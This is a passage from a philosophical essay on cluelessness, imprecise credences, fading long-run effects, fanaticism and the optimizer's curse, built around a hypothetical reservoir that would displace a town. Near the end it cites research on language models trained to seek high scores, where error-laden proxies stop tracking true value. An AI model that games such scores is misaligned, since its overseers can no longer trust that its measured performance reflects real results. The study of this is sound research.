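One of Lewis's objections is that the rule for comparing acts lets any single member of the credal set block a verdict. If an act comes out better on nearly all the members and worse on one, the rule doesn't count it as better than its alternative. Lewis thinks we usually have some idea which members are more plausible. Someone may be unable to rule out either a 5 percent or a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow and still find one of them more reasonable. The rule ignores that impression, which seems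 wasteful.

He also objects that people with very wide credal sets can't learn. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, so your set allows every probability of heads between 0 and 1. You toss it a thousand times and get 900 heads. Your set may still run from near 0 to near 1, because for any result, it contained some members that the result would barely change. Similarly, a planner could collect evidence about dams for decades and still be unable to compare building one with doing nothing.

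This objection succeeds against anyone who adds probabilities to a credal set at will. If an opponent of the reservoir could include any imaginable probability, they could make every public project look doubtful. The width of the set therefore needs evidence too. In the reservoir example, engineers and historians supplied the 5 percent ceilings, and better evidence could lower them.

Lewis's positive case comes from forecasting. In December 2017 the website Good Judgment Open asked whether another member of the European Union would schedule a referendum on leaving the Union or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries, but he estimated the probability at 10 percent, and no country scheduled one. Someone whose range ran from 2 to 60 percent could not have said whether an even-money bet against a referendum was better than no bet. The site scores forecasts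 on a Brier scale from 0 (best) to 2, on which always answering 50 percent would score 0.5. Over all his forecasts, Lewis averaged about 0.23, and the median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. Rough guesses about complicated politics can therefore be better than chance, and Lewis thinks guesses about the long run differ from them only in degree.

He acknowledges that nobody can check this directly, because there is no record of long-run consequences to compare guesses with. DiGiovanni counts the forecasting record as weak evidence that our guesses track the truth, but thinks we also have reason to suspect systematic bias, and no clear way to weigh one against the other. The difference in degree could also be large. A forecaster who misjudges a referendum finds out within a year or so and can adjust, but the reservoir's planners will never find out whether they misjudged its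 long-run effects.

Even if Lewis is right, his argument doesn't show that the government should build the reservoir now. Suppose the defenders' best guess is a 3 percent chance of success and a 1.5 percent chance of backfire. The plan is then worth +500 units, and if they had to decide immediately, Lewis would tell them to go ahead. But suppose another year of study is equally likely to raise the gap between the two probabilities to 3.5 points or to lower it to −0.5. The plan would then be worth either +2,500 or −1,500. If the government waits for the study and builds only if the gap rises, the expected value is half of 2,500, or 1,250 units. The study is therefore worth up to 750 units, which is more than the 500 expected from building now. For this reason Lewis thinks it is often a mistake to act on a fragile guess when we could improve it.

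### Hard questions and hopeless ones

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that DiGiovanni confuses difficulty with hopelessness. Chappell grants that it can be extremely hard to tell which act is best, but denies this shows that no one could reach a reasonable view by investigating further. DiGiovanni doesn't quite claim that no one could. Asked whether people must always remain clueless, he replied that much more evidence and better models might make some acts comparable, but that such evidence and models seem very hard to get.

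Chappell also distinguishes how people should arrive at a probability from which probability their evidence best supports, two questions that arguments about arbitrariness tend to treat as one. The evidence may best support a precise probability even if nobody can describe a reliable method for finding it. But that possibility doesn't help a planner defend one number to someone who has studied the same evidence and prefers another.

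Chappell's most striking example is nuclear war. He thinks we can reasonably expect starting one to be bad for the world overall, and that we should be surer of this than of DiGiovanni's three premises together. A commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who believes the survivors of a nuclear war would build a more peaceful world, and asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's. Chappell answered that a sceptic can ask the same question about any belief, such as the belief that the future will resemble the past. The commenter replied that we have good reason to trust people who say that jumping off a cliff is deadly, because those who thought otherwise died. Nobody has had similar feedback about the effects of a war over all of time.

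Both have a point, but about different claims. The immediate effects of nuclear war are so terrible, and so well understood, that anyone who defends starting one would need extraordinary evidence of later benefits, even if we can't estimate those benefits. The commenter is right that horror at the immediate effects is not evidence about the next million years.

Chappell proposes connecting the two with a principle he calls Value Correlation, under which acts with good visible effects are more likely to turn out well than badly in the long run. Saving lives and giving people more control over their own affairs should tend to have good further effects, though with many exceptions. He offers this as common sense and doesn't measure it. If he is right, the principle counts against costly means, since their visible effects are bad. In the reservoir case, that is a reason to consider backfire more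 likely than success until the planners produce specific evidence to the contrary.

He also attacks the normative premise, using an argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two closed bags each hold a ticket, one for a holiday in the Alps and one for a holiday at the beach, and the right-hand bag also contains $20. You don't know which ticket is in which bag. You find the holidays so different that you prefer neither, even with $20 added to one of them. You should obviously take the right-hand bag, although you know you would have no preference once you saw the tickets. So it seems you can be justified in preferring an option even if you don't expect that you would still prefer it once you knew more.

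The commenter replied that DiGiovanni's idealised self reasons better than we do but has no extra information, so it wouldn't know which ticket was in which bag either and would also take the $20. This answer seems right. The case works because you have the same evidence about both bags, apart from the money, whereas the reservoir's defender has different evidence about clearing the town than about leaving it alone.

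### The 2026 critiques competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, announced a competition for responses to DiGiovanni's argument. In *Announcing*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) invited writers to attack a premise, show that the conclusion doesn't follow, or accept the conclusion and explain what an altruist should do anyway. Besides the ordinary prizes, they offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a promising new solution.

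The Forum received 76 essays. Aldred (2026) reported in *Results* that the judges did not award the large prize because no entry had significantly changed their minds. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton (one of Kollin's co-authors), so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument can withstand criticism. Their comments on the winning essays are more useful.

In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks us to imagine a claim so obscure that our evidence allows it any probability from below 1 percent to above 99 percent. We can save 100 people if the claim is true, save 100 if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither bet is better than saving one person for certain, because each saves fewer than one person on average at some probability in the range. Now suppose we toss a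 fair coin to choose between the bets. We then save an average of 50 people, whatever the probability of the claim. The coin toss is better than saving one person at every probability in the range, so some acts are better than others even when we are completely clueless about the claim.

This works because saving one person isn't the best option at any probability. Thornley concludes that we shouldn't choose such acts, and that we may choose any act that is uniquely best on at least one member of the credal set. He also proposed a quick test for finding acts to reject. A $5 donation to the wish-granting charity seemed to fail the test, because it could hardly be better than both a $4.99 donation and a $5.01 donation. A reader pointed out that the three donations might be equally good, and Thornley accepted that the test doesn't work.

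Clifton raised a different problem with the coin. Before tossing it, we prefer the toss to saving one person. Once it lands, we face one of the bets and no longer prefer that bet to saving one person. We would need to commit in advance to a plan that we would later have no reason to prefer.

Thornley's rule would forbid some costly acts, but it doesn't settle the reservoir case. Clearing the town is best if there is a 5 percent chance of success and no chance of backfire, while leaving the town alone is best if those figures are reversed. If these are the only two options, the rule permits both.

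Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that under maximality a single contrary probability assignment can turn a clear preference into none at all. He suggests that one act can be better than another to a degree. One example measure is the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. The score is 1 or −1 when the ranges only just fail to overlap.

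The reservoir's range has a midpoint of −1,000 and a half-width of 5,000, while leaving the town alone is worth exactly zero. Clearing the town therefore scores −0.2, which counts mildly against it. The malaria charity's range has a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, which gives it a score of −0.76 compared with the wish-granting charity.

Such scores are only as reliable as the ends of the ranges. If the engineers raised the ceiling on the reservoir's chance of success from 5 to 8 percent, the range would run from −6,000 to +7,000 and its midpoint would be +500, so a change in the most optimistic estimate alone would reverse the verdict. Aldred quotes a judge who worried that the boundaries of our credal sets are too vague even for verdicts of degree. Vinding replies that vague boundaries are a reason to prefer his approach, since a small shift in a boundary moves a midpoint only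 slightly but can completely overturn maximality's verdict.

The other second-place essay, by "Impartial Partially" (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026), defends a form of bracketing, which means deciding by the effects one has grounds to judge.

In September 2026 DiGiovanni answered several misunderstandings in the entries. The normative premise requires only that we have grounds for an expectation about what our idealised selves would conclude, not that we know it. The balance of reasons has to favour an act, so finding a reason for it isn't enough. DiGiovanni also thinks we have positive grounds for expecting important unknown considerations on both sides, and no clear way to weigh them, so the argument doesn't rest on the mere possibility of unknown harms.

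### Permission for both choices

If building the reservoir and not building it are incomparable, neither the minister who says it is worth the loss of the town nor the campaigner who says it will do more harm than good is justified. Each is relying on some of the probability assignments in the credal set and ignoring the rest.

Maximality permits us to go ahead with a plan when the evidence can't show that another act is better. It would also have permitted the opposite act if we had chosen that first, so the permission gives no support to our original choice. Supporters of a plan sometimes treat it as support anyway. In a discussion of DiGiovanni's summary, one commenter argued that cluelessness is irrelevant because, if it can't show that another act is better, we should go ahead with the act we had already chosen. A minister who defends a sacrifice by saying "nobody can prove we are wrong"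 is no longer claiming that its results justify it.

The freedom to choose either way can also lead to bad sequences of choices. Suppose the government plans to clear the town and pay the compensation worth 100 units. It then switches to leaving the town alone, and later to clearing the town without compensation. Each switch is permissible because the old and new plans are incomparable. Yet the final plan is 100 units worse than the first on every member of the credal set.

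Some philosophers conclude that rational people can't treat acts as incomparable. DiGiovanni replies that their argument assumes people should ignore the options they have already passed up whenever they make a new choice. A government that remembers its first plan can refuse a final switch to a worse one. Asking this of governments seems reasonable, although a new government may not feel bound by what its predecessor turned down.

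Since we can't rank the two choices by their consequences, the government can choose between them for other reasons. It may have promised the townspeople that they could stay, or they may have a right to their homes. Keynes's duty to the present community is another reason. None of these reasons depends on what the climate will be like in a century.

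## How quickly the predictable effect of an act fades

A planner who sets credal sets aside and settles on single probabilities, as Lewis recommends, still has to ask whether the reservoir's effect will last until people need it. An earthquake might destroy the dam, and the region would then have no reservoir whether or not the government had built one. Cheap desalination might arrive, and the region would then have enough water either way. Suppose each year carries a chance r of some such event. The chance that none occurs within a century is about e^(−100r), where e is roughly 2.718. If we leave out backfire and treat the whole benefit as arriving in the hundredth year, the plan is worth

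100,000p × e^(−100r) − 1,000,

where p is now the chance that the dam works if nothing undoes its effect.

If r is 0.1 percent a year, the effect has a 90 percent chance of lasting the century, and the break-even probability rises only from 1 percent to about 1.1 percent. If r is 1 percent, that chance is 37 percent and the break-even probability is 2.7 percent. For a defender who puts p at 3 percent, the expected gain would then fall from 2,000 units to about 100. If r is 5 percent, the break-even probability would be 148 percent, so even certain success would not justify the plan. The engineers in the example put p at 5 percent at most, and on their figures the expected gain turns negative once r passes 1.6 percent.

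Unlike a discount for mere lateness, r counts only the chance that the act will no longer make a difference.

The reservoir's benefit has a fixed size, so a high enough r always makes it negligible. Longtermists have a much larger benefit in mind. If humanity survives and spreads, each later century could contain far more people than the last, and the value at stake might grow faster than our influence shrinks.

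### Tarsney's model

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, built a model to test this. A charity has $1 million. If it spends the money on public health in poor countries, people gain about 10,000 years of healthy life, which Tarsney calls one valon. It could instead pay for research on pandemics that might destroy civilisation. The research is the better choice only if its expected value is more than one valon.

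The research is meant to increase, by an amount Δ, the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years. Tarsney assumed that if everyone worked on nothing else for that thousand years, they could raise the chance by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10^16 hours that people will work in that time, so Δ is 2 × 10^−14, or one in 50 trillion. He considers this figure far too low and chose it to be unfavourable to longtermism.

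After the thousand years, "nullifying events" can cancel the difference that the research made. A catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the research helped to save. Or, if humanity has died out, another intelligent species may evolve or arrive from space and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity got through the first thousand years. If these events occur at a combined rate of r a year, the research is worth

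Δ × ∫ (E + S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt,

where the integral adds up the value of every year t, from the thousand-year mark until the last stars burn out in about 10^14 years. E is the value of a year of civilisation on Earth, which Tarsney put at 600,000 valons, or six billion years of healthy life. S is the yearly value of each settled star, 30,000 valons, which corresponds to 300 million people. The number of settled stars is n(t). Settlers set out at the thousand-year mark and travel at a tenth of the speed of light in all directions, so n(t) grows with the cube of time. Growth slows after 1.3 million years, when they have filled the Milky Way.

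If the predictable effect fades at any constant rate r, its expected value eventually shrinks towards zero, because e^(−rt) falls faster than t³ grows, but the total before then may be enormous. When cubic growth accounts for most of the total, the total is proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the research 10,000 times as valuable. Tarsney also ran a version in which people never leave the solar system and civilisation ends within 500 million years.

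| Chance of a nullifying event each year | Value of the research with space settlement (valons) | Without space settlement (valons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

With space settlement, the research beats public health if r is below about 1 in 7,400 a year. Without it, r must be below 1 in 83 million, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding. He thinks r will be less than 1 in 100 but finds no good way to narrow it further. The threshold without settlement depends heavily on his pessimistic inputs. If Δ were one in ten billion and the solar system supported a hundred times as much value as today, the research would beat public health at any r below 0.6 percent.

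A distant end is likely to have a low r only if it would be hard to undo once achieved and hard to achieve later if missed now. Survival meets both conditions, but political reform usually doesn't, because a later generation can repeal a good constitution or adopt one that its ancestors didn't. Tarsney therefore expects r to be higher for changes in institutions and values than for survival. This counts against the revolutionaries whom Herzen and Dewey criticised, because those revolutionaries asked for sacrifices for the sake of institutional change.

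### Thorstad's three limits

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad doubts that far-future effects are large enough to decide most choices. One reason is what he calls rapid diminution, where the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows. Suppose an act's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of ten lives. The chance of saving more than fifty lives is then below one in a million, and the chance of saving billions is too small to matter.

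His evidence comes from research on how long the effects of historical events last. American bombers devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, yet half a century later researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the areas hit hardest and those hit least. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some other effects may have lasted for centuries. The parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade seem to have less social trust today, although critics dispute such findings. If this finding is right, the slave trade had bad effects in the long run as well as terrible ones at the time.

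Thorstad's second limit, washing out, is that possible good and bad effects largely cancel out. Rome's destruction of Carthage shaped the Western world, but even now it is hard to say whether for better or worse. He starts from a form of the principle of indifference, which treats gains and losses of any given size as equally likely, and argues that weak evidence should change those probabilities only a little. The doubts about that principle apply here too. He also points out that value has many parts, including health, education and the number of people alive, so it is harder to forecast than any one of them.

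The third limit is option unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible acts, as opposed to possible outcomes. For example, there may be seventeen children somewhere whose sight, if saved on certain days, would put the whole world on a better path. No donor could find them, so this option doesn't help anyone choose. Someone defending a costly means has already named the act, and the overlooked options may include gentler ways to reach the same end.

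Thorstad allows an exception for asteroids. In the 1990s the United States began the Space Guard Survey, which has found about 95 percent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide for $70 million. The three limits have little force here because extinction would be permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and the survey's method was already known.

Thorstad's calculation for the survey uses one impact every 600,000 years, a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would cause extinction, and at least 10 trillion future lives. He arrives at about $7 for each future life saved, but this figure leaves out the chance of an impact. With that chance included, the survey would save about 1,700 future lives in expectation over the next century, at roughly $42,000 each, while good health charities can save a life for several thousand dollars. If the future contains a thousand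 times as many lives, the survey's cost per life falls to $42. Even in the best-measured case, whether the survey saves lives for less money than the charities depends on how many people will ever live, and the estimates Thorstad cites run from 10^13 to 10^55.

In a comment on *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers 2025), Trammell replied that Greaves and MacAskill had answered Thorstad in advance. They had argued that donations to asteroid monitoring do more than twice as much good in the long run as donations to the best health charity do in the short run. Anyone deciding where to give a dollar could give it to asteroid monitoring, so far-future effects would decide every such choice. Other commenters objected that asteroid monitoring may not need more money, and that most longtermists favour other causes, which Thorstad's limits affect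 much more.

Trammell also questioned the evidence from Hiroshima. If the bomb set the city back ten years on a path of steady growth, the city would soon regain its old size but still be smaller at every later date than it would have been without the bomb. This is a good objection to the figures for the two cities, but a weaker one to the comparisons between heavily and lightly bombed areas.

The dispute over asteroids matters less to the case for costly means than it seems to, because watching for asteroids costs money but doesn't force anyone from their home. Greaves and MacAskill could be right about every donation without having shown that distant benefits justify any serious harm to people now.

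### The billion-year future

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, goes further than Thorstad and argues that effects more than a billion years away should have no influence on our decisions. One of his arguments is that physics leaves some chance that the universe lasts forever and that almost every act has infinitely many good and bad effects. If giving $1 million to charity does an amount of good m in the near term, its total value in such a universe is m + ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. The total value of spending the money on burning down a neighbour's house is also undefined. Even a 0.1 percent chance of such a universe makes both expected values undefined. A longtermist can avoid this by ignoring everything after some date, but then has to explain why the date shouldn't be earlier.

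Schwitzgebel's second argument is that we have no idea which present acts would be good for the world in a billion years. To show how easily people can invent a case for almost anything, he makes one for nuclear war. Suppose a war has a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 percent a century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3 to 14.0 percent. Schwitzgebel doesn't believe this argument, but he thinks the usual stories about how to protect the distant future are no better supported.

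The example also shows that a defence of killing perhaps billions of people can depend on a few hundredths of a percentage point, a difference nobody could measure. If the survivors reduced the risk only to 1.96 percent, the war would lower humanity's chances instead of raising them.

In his third argument, Schwitzgebel grants that we can tell good acts from bad and asks how long the effects of good acts will last. If events have a 50 percent chance of cancelling an effect each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is one in 2^10,000,000. He also tries much more favorable assumptions, in which we get through a dangerous period and each million years afterwards carries a 1 percent chance of cancellation. The chance is then still only 0.004 percent.

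None of this counts much against the reservoir plan, because a 50 percent loss each century would only double its break-even probability to 2 percent. Schwitzgebel thinks we should make humble guesses about the next several hundred years, and he supports work on climate change and AI risk for that reason. His arguments apply to people who justify a present harm by citing the trillions of lives that might exist more than a billion years from now.

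### Uncertainty about the rate itself

The usual reply to these critics is that they take one view of how fast effects fade and ignore the chance that they are wrong. Chappell (2022), in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel*, answered an earlier version of the case by pointing out that humanity might become very hard to destroy, for instance by spreading to other stars. Any non-trivial chance of this makes the expected value of the future enormous. Schwitzgebel replied that he might accept a chance of about 1 percent, which would divide the expected value by 100 but still leave it very large, so he would need his other arguments too.

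An example with two values of r shows why the arithmetic behind Chappell's reply is sound. Suppose the reservoir's planners think that r is either 0.1 percent or 5 percent a year, with equal probability. The dam's effect has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century at the lower rate and a 0.7 percent chance at the higher rate. The average of these chances is 46 percent, which makes the break-even probability 2.2 percent. It would be a mistake to average the rates instead, because the resulting rate of 2.55 percent gives the effect only an 8 percent chance of lasting a century and raises the break-even probability to 13 percent.

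Almost all of the 46 percent comes from the low rate, and the low rate's share grows over longer periods. The average chance that the effect lasts a thousand years is 18 percent, the same as if r were known to be 0.17 percent. As Tarsney explains, an effect that has lasted a long time probably has a low rate. If the dam's effect survives its first century, the probability that its rate is the low one rises from 50 to 99 percent.

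A small chance of a low rate wouldn't be enough to justify the reservoir, however. If the planners give the low rate a probability of 1 percent, the effect has a 1.6 percent chance of lasting the century, and the break-even probability is 64 percent. The reply works only if the benefit becomes vastly larger when r is low, as in Tarsney's model. Suppose space settlement is certain, and r is 1 in 1,000 except for a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is 1 in a million. The research is then worth about 47,000 valons, although at the average rate it would be worth less than a thousandth of a valon.

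The same reasoning arises in a dispute about extinction risk. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argued that a high risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it. For example, if the risk is 20 percent in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 1 percent in every century, the figure rises from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases because later risks remain.

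The gain becomes huge only if the present is a "time of perils", after which the risk drops sharply. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk is worth about 2,000 centuries. Someone who gives this scenario a 1 percent probability, and otherwise expects a constant risk, should still value removing this century's risk at about 21 centuries.

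In the Reflective Altruism post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad quotes Chappell making this point and objects to the 1 percent. Thorstad thinks people need extensive argument before they assign a substantial probability to a strong and implausible claim. Chappell answers that the number was only an illustration of how expected value works. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he finds about 0.1 to 5 percent reasonable for the risk of a global existential catastrophe this century and leans towards 1 percent, though he admits that these numbers are basically made up.

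Each is right about a different step. We should average over the values of r that we can't rule out, so showing that a low rate is unlikely doesn't refute the longtermist. But the average depends almost entirely on the probability given to the low rate, and a planner needs a reason to choose one in a thousand instead of one in a trillion. If a serious harm depends on that choice, the fourth premise requires a good reason.

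### Tiny chances of vast value

Tarsney looked for probabilities so low that going lower would be overconfident, rather than trying to settle the right ones. He gave space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is 1 in a million or less. The research is then worth at least 47 valons, even with his low figure for Δ. He also gave a one-in-a-million chance to a future in which people surround stars with computers that run vast numbers of happy minds, and a one-in-a-hundred chance to space travel at 80 percent of the speed of light. Together these raise the research's value to at least 160 billion valons. One reviewer put the probability of some of these assumptions as low as 10^−1000, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

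If we maximise expected value, the size of the future outweighs the loss of predictability. But on some reasonable views of the world, most of that expected value comes from a combination of events with a joint probability of perhaps 10^−18 or less. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let such tiny chances of vast value decide what to do. In the standard example, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. If you give the promise any fixed, nonzero probability, then handing over the wallet has the higher expected value once the reward is large enough. Schwitzgebel suggests that your confidence should fall sharply as the promised reward grows, so that a larger promise doesn't raise the expected value of handing over the wallet.

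Tarsney offers a rough test for fanaticism, which measures how much probability we must remove equally from the best and worst outcomes before a different act comes out best. If the reservoir plan has a 3 percent chance of success and no chance of backfiring, it is better than leaving the town alone until we remove about 2 percent from each end. The plan may still be a bad idea, but defending it isn't fanatical by this test. For the pandemic research, removing something like 10^−18 might be enough to change which act is best on a pessimistic view. On a more optimistic view of Δ and space settlement, it would take 10^−8 or more.

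A common way to avoid fanaticism, described in Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But small risks add up. Suppose we ignore any probability below one in a billion, and a factory exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-two-billion risk of death. If we considered each person separately, we would ignore the risk, even though we should expect four people to die. Tarsney's test avoids this problem by cutting from the whole range of outcomes, but we still have to decide how much to cut.

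Rejecting fanaticism has another drawback. Suppose engineers offer a series of dam designs, each with ten times the benefit of the previous one and 99 percent of its chance of success. Each design looks clearly better than the last, but after 2,000 steps an initial 5 percent chance of success has fallen to about one in ten billion. Accepting every step therefore leads to fanaticism. Someone who refuses to sacrifice the town for so small a chance must reject one of the steps, and so turn down ten times the benefit to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.

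Nobody has found a rule that avoids both results without creating other problems. Tarsney has proposed one that permits people to ignore small probabilities under some conditions, and he finds that his own example is a borderline case. This makes it hard to be confident that a chance of 10^−18 justifies a sacrifice, because the answer depends on an unsolved problem in decision theory as well as on the facts.

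### High stakes and moral constraints

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions, the best options are among the few that are best for the very long run. This is a claim about value, and many people think it is sometimes wrong to do what has the best results. To get from value to duty, longtermists argue that the duty to do good grows stronger as the stakes rise, and that a strong enough duty can override others. Most of us accept something like this in ordinary life, where saving a stranger's life overrides a promise to meet a friend. If the far future contains trillions of people, the stakes might seem high enough to override almost any rule that protects people now.

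Thorstad points out that this step is only as strong as the claim about value. If the far future adds only a little to an act's expected value, the duty to promote it is weak and ordinary duties still hold. Greaves and MacAskill's main examples, such as donations to asteroid monitoring, also don't require anyone to break a serious moral rule, so a government that clears a town would be applying the argument to a much harder case.

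Anyone who argues from high stakes must also show that the act would make things better rather than worse. Tarsney assumed that the pandemic research would raise humanity's chance of survival, and he set aside harmful side effects. But he notes that Δ can be negative. If r is 1 in a million and the research lowers the chance of survival by one in 50 trillion, the charity has done 47 million valons of harm. We may have fair grounds to think that Δ is positive for well-run pandemic research, but we have much more reason to doubt it for a war or a forced clearance.

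In the reservoir example, suppose again that the plan can backfire, and that the effects of backfire and success fade at the same annual rate, r. The plan is then worth 100,000(p − q) × e^(−100r) − 1,000 units, where p is the probability of success, q is the probability of backfire, and each is between 0 and 5 percent. If r is zero, this gives the original range of −6,000 to +4,000 units. If r is 1 percent a year, the range narrows to between about −2,800 and +800. If r is above about 1.6 percent, the plan's value is negative for every p and q in that range.

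A defender can avoid this result by arguing that the dam's effects will last, but then the harm from a backfire will last too, and the defender again needs evidence that p exceeds q. Without it, the government can't say that the expected benefit is large enough to override the townspeople's right to their homes.

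## Why estimates of distant benefits tend to be too high

A government's evidence that a plan is more likely to succeed than to backfire is usually someone's estimate, and estimates contain errors. If the errors were as likely to make a plan look worse as better, they would widen the range of possible values without moving its centre. But people carry out the plans that look best, and a plan may look best only because someone has overestimated its benefits. The single figure that a plan's defender reports is therefore likely to be too high, and it also leaves out the wide range of possible values.

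### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose two options are equally good, and an analyst's estimate of each is independently as likely to be too high as too low, by the same fixed amount. Someone who picks the option with the higher estimate will overestimate its value 75 percent of the time, because that is how often at least one of the two estimates is too high. This happens even though each estimate is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed how general it is.

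Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short version of the proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average, and that true value is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. On average, then, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

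The gap grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of three estimates is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of the typical error). The highest of ten is too high by an average of 1.54. Suppose the government assesses ten valleys for its reservoir, each plan is really worth −1,000 units, and the errors have a standard deviation of 2,000. The highest estimate will average −1,000 + 1.54 × 2,000, or about +2,080. That is almost exactly the gain the reservoir's defender reported, even though the government would lose 1,000 units whichever valley it flooded.

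The same thing happens with a single valley if the government builds only when the estimate is above zero. If a plan is actually worth −1,000, an estimate with that much error has a 31 percent chance of being above zero, and the estimates above zero average about +1,300.

Estimates of distant benefits contain more error than estimates of near ones, so a government that chooses a plan for its high estimate tends to overestimate distant plans by more. Suppose a road repair and a century-long water scheme are both worth nothing, and their estimates have standard deviations of 100 and 3,000 units respectively. A government that picks the higher estimate will choose each about half the time. When it chooses the road, it will have overestimated the road's value by about 3 units on average, and when it chooses the water scheme, by about 2,400.

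The curse weakens if one option is clearly better than the rest, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they originally calculated an average disappointment of 0.22 standard deviations, which they later corrected to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler 2007). Errors also matter less when the options share them. If all ten valleys depend on the same climate forecast, a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't favour any valley over the others, though it still favours building somewhere over building nowhere.

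If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, even though that estimate tends to be too high. But the defence of a costly means depends on the size of the benefit, because the benefit has to exceed the cost.

This selection makes the winning plan's distant harms look too small, because underestimating the chance of backfire raises a plan's estimate just as much as overestimating the chance of success. But anyone who goes looking for harms will make the opposite mistake. If an opponent studies ten ways the dam might fail and publicises the one with the worst estimated damage, that estimate is probably too high.

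### Correcting an estimate by what similar plans achieve

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, which is what we would have expected from that kind of option before seeing the estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrated this in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) with a website that ranks beers. The site in effect gave every beer ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews therefore scored only 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70.

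Karnofsky applied the same idea to charities. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected value is an average of the prior's centre and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). When the prior is centred on zero, with a standard deviation of s, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of e, this becomes

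corrected benefit = estimate × s² / (s² + e²).

The most favourable figures for the reservoir, a 5 percent chance of success and no chance of backfire, give an expected benefit of 5,000 units before we subtract the loss of the town. Suppose that the benefits of such plans are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1,000. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 500, the corrected benefit is 4,000 units, well above the 1,000 units lost with the town. If the error's standard deviation is 5,000, the corrected benefit is only about 192 units, and the plan has a net loss of about 808.

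A larger estimated benefit doesn't help if the error grows with it. If the error equals the estimate, an estimate of X standard deviations of the prior shrinks to X/(X² + 1). With a standard deviation of 1,000 units, an estimate of 5,000 units shrinks to about 192, and an estimate of 100,000 shrinks to about 10. Karnofsky used this reasoning to explain why we can ignore a stranger who demands money and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if we refuse.

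The result depends heavily on the bell curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, points out that his prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the centre about 10^22 times less likely than an average one. That almost rules out extraordinary successes before anyone looks at the evidence. If extraordinary plans are rare but real, the prior should have a heavy tail, where probability falls much more slowly as values become more extreme.

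Suppose 99 percent of plans follow the same bell curve as before, and the other 1 percent follow one that is ten times as wide. An estimate of 20,000 units with an error of 5,000 would shrink to about 770 under the original bell curve alone, too little to outweigh the loss of the town. Under the mixture of the two curves, it would shrink only to about 11,000. Ignoring a heavy tail can be worse than making no correction at all, as *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) found in simulations where the true effects had very heavy tails.

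But the heavier tail barely changes the reservoir's result. Its estimate of 5,000 with an error of 5,000 shrinks to about 218 units instead of 192, because an error that large can easily produce such an estimate alone. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, explains that a heavy-tailed prior has little influence on the result when it conflicts sharply with the data, whereas a bell-curve prior produces a result between the two. Gagnon assumes that the data can be trusted, which is in dispute for a benefit a century away.

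Errors can have heavy tails too. While studying how developers train language models to seek high scores, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* about scores that are the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value falls back to what it would have been without selection as the required score rises. If the error has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit.

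Estimates of distant benefits may often have heavy-tailed errors, which are the unfavourable kind, because analysts tend to build these estimates by multiplying uncertain figures, and the errors in a product usually have heavier tails than the errors in a sum. The problem can be worse when the error depends on the true value. In one example in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), errors tend to be larger where the true value is smaller, and pursuing ever higher estimates drives the true value to zero.

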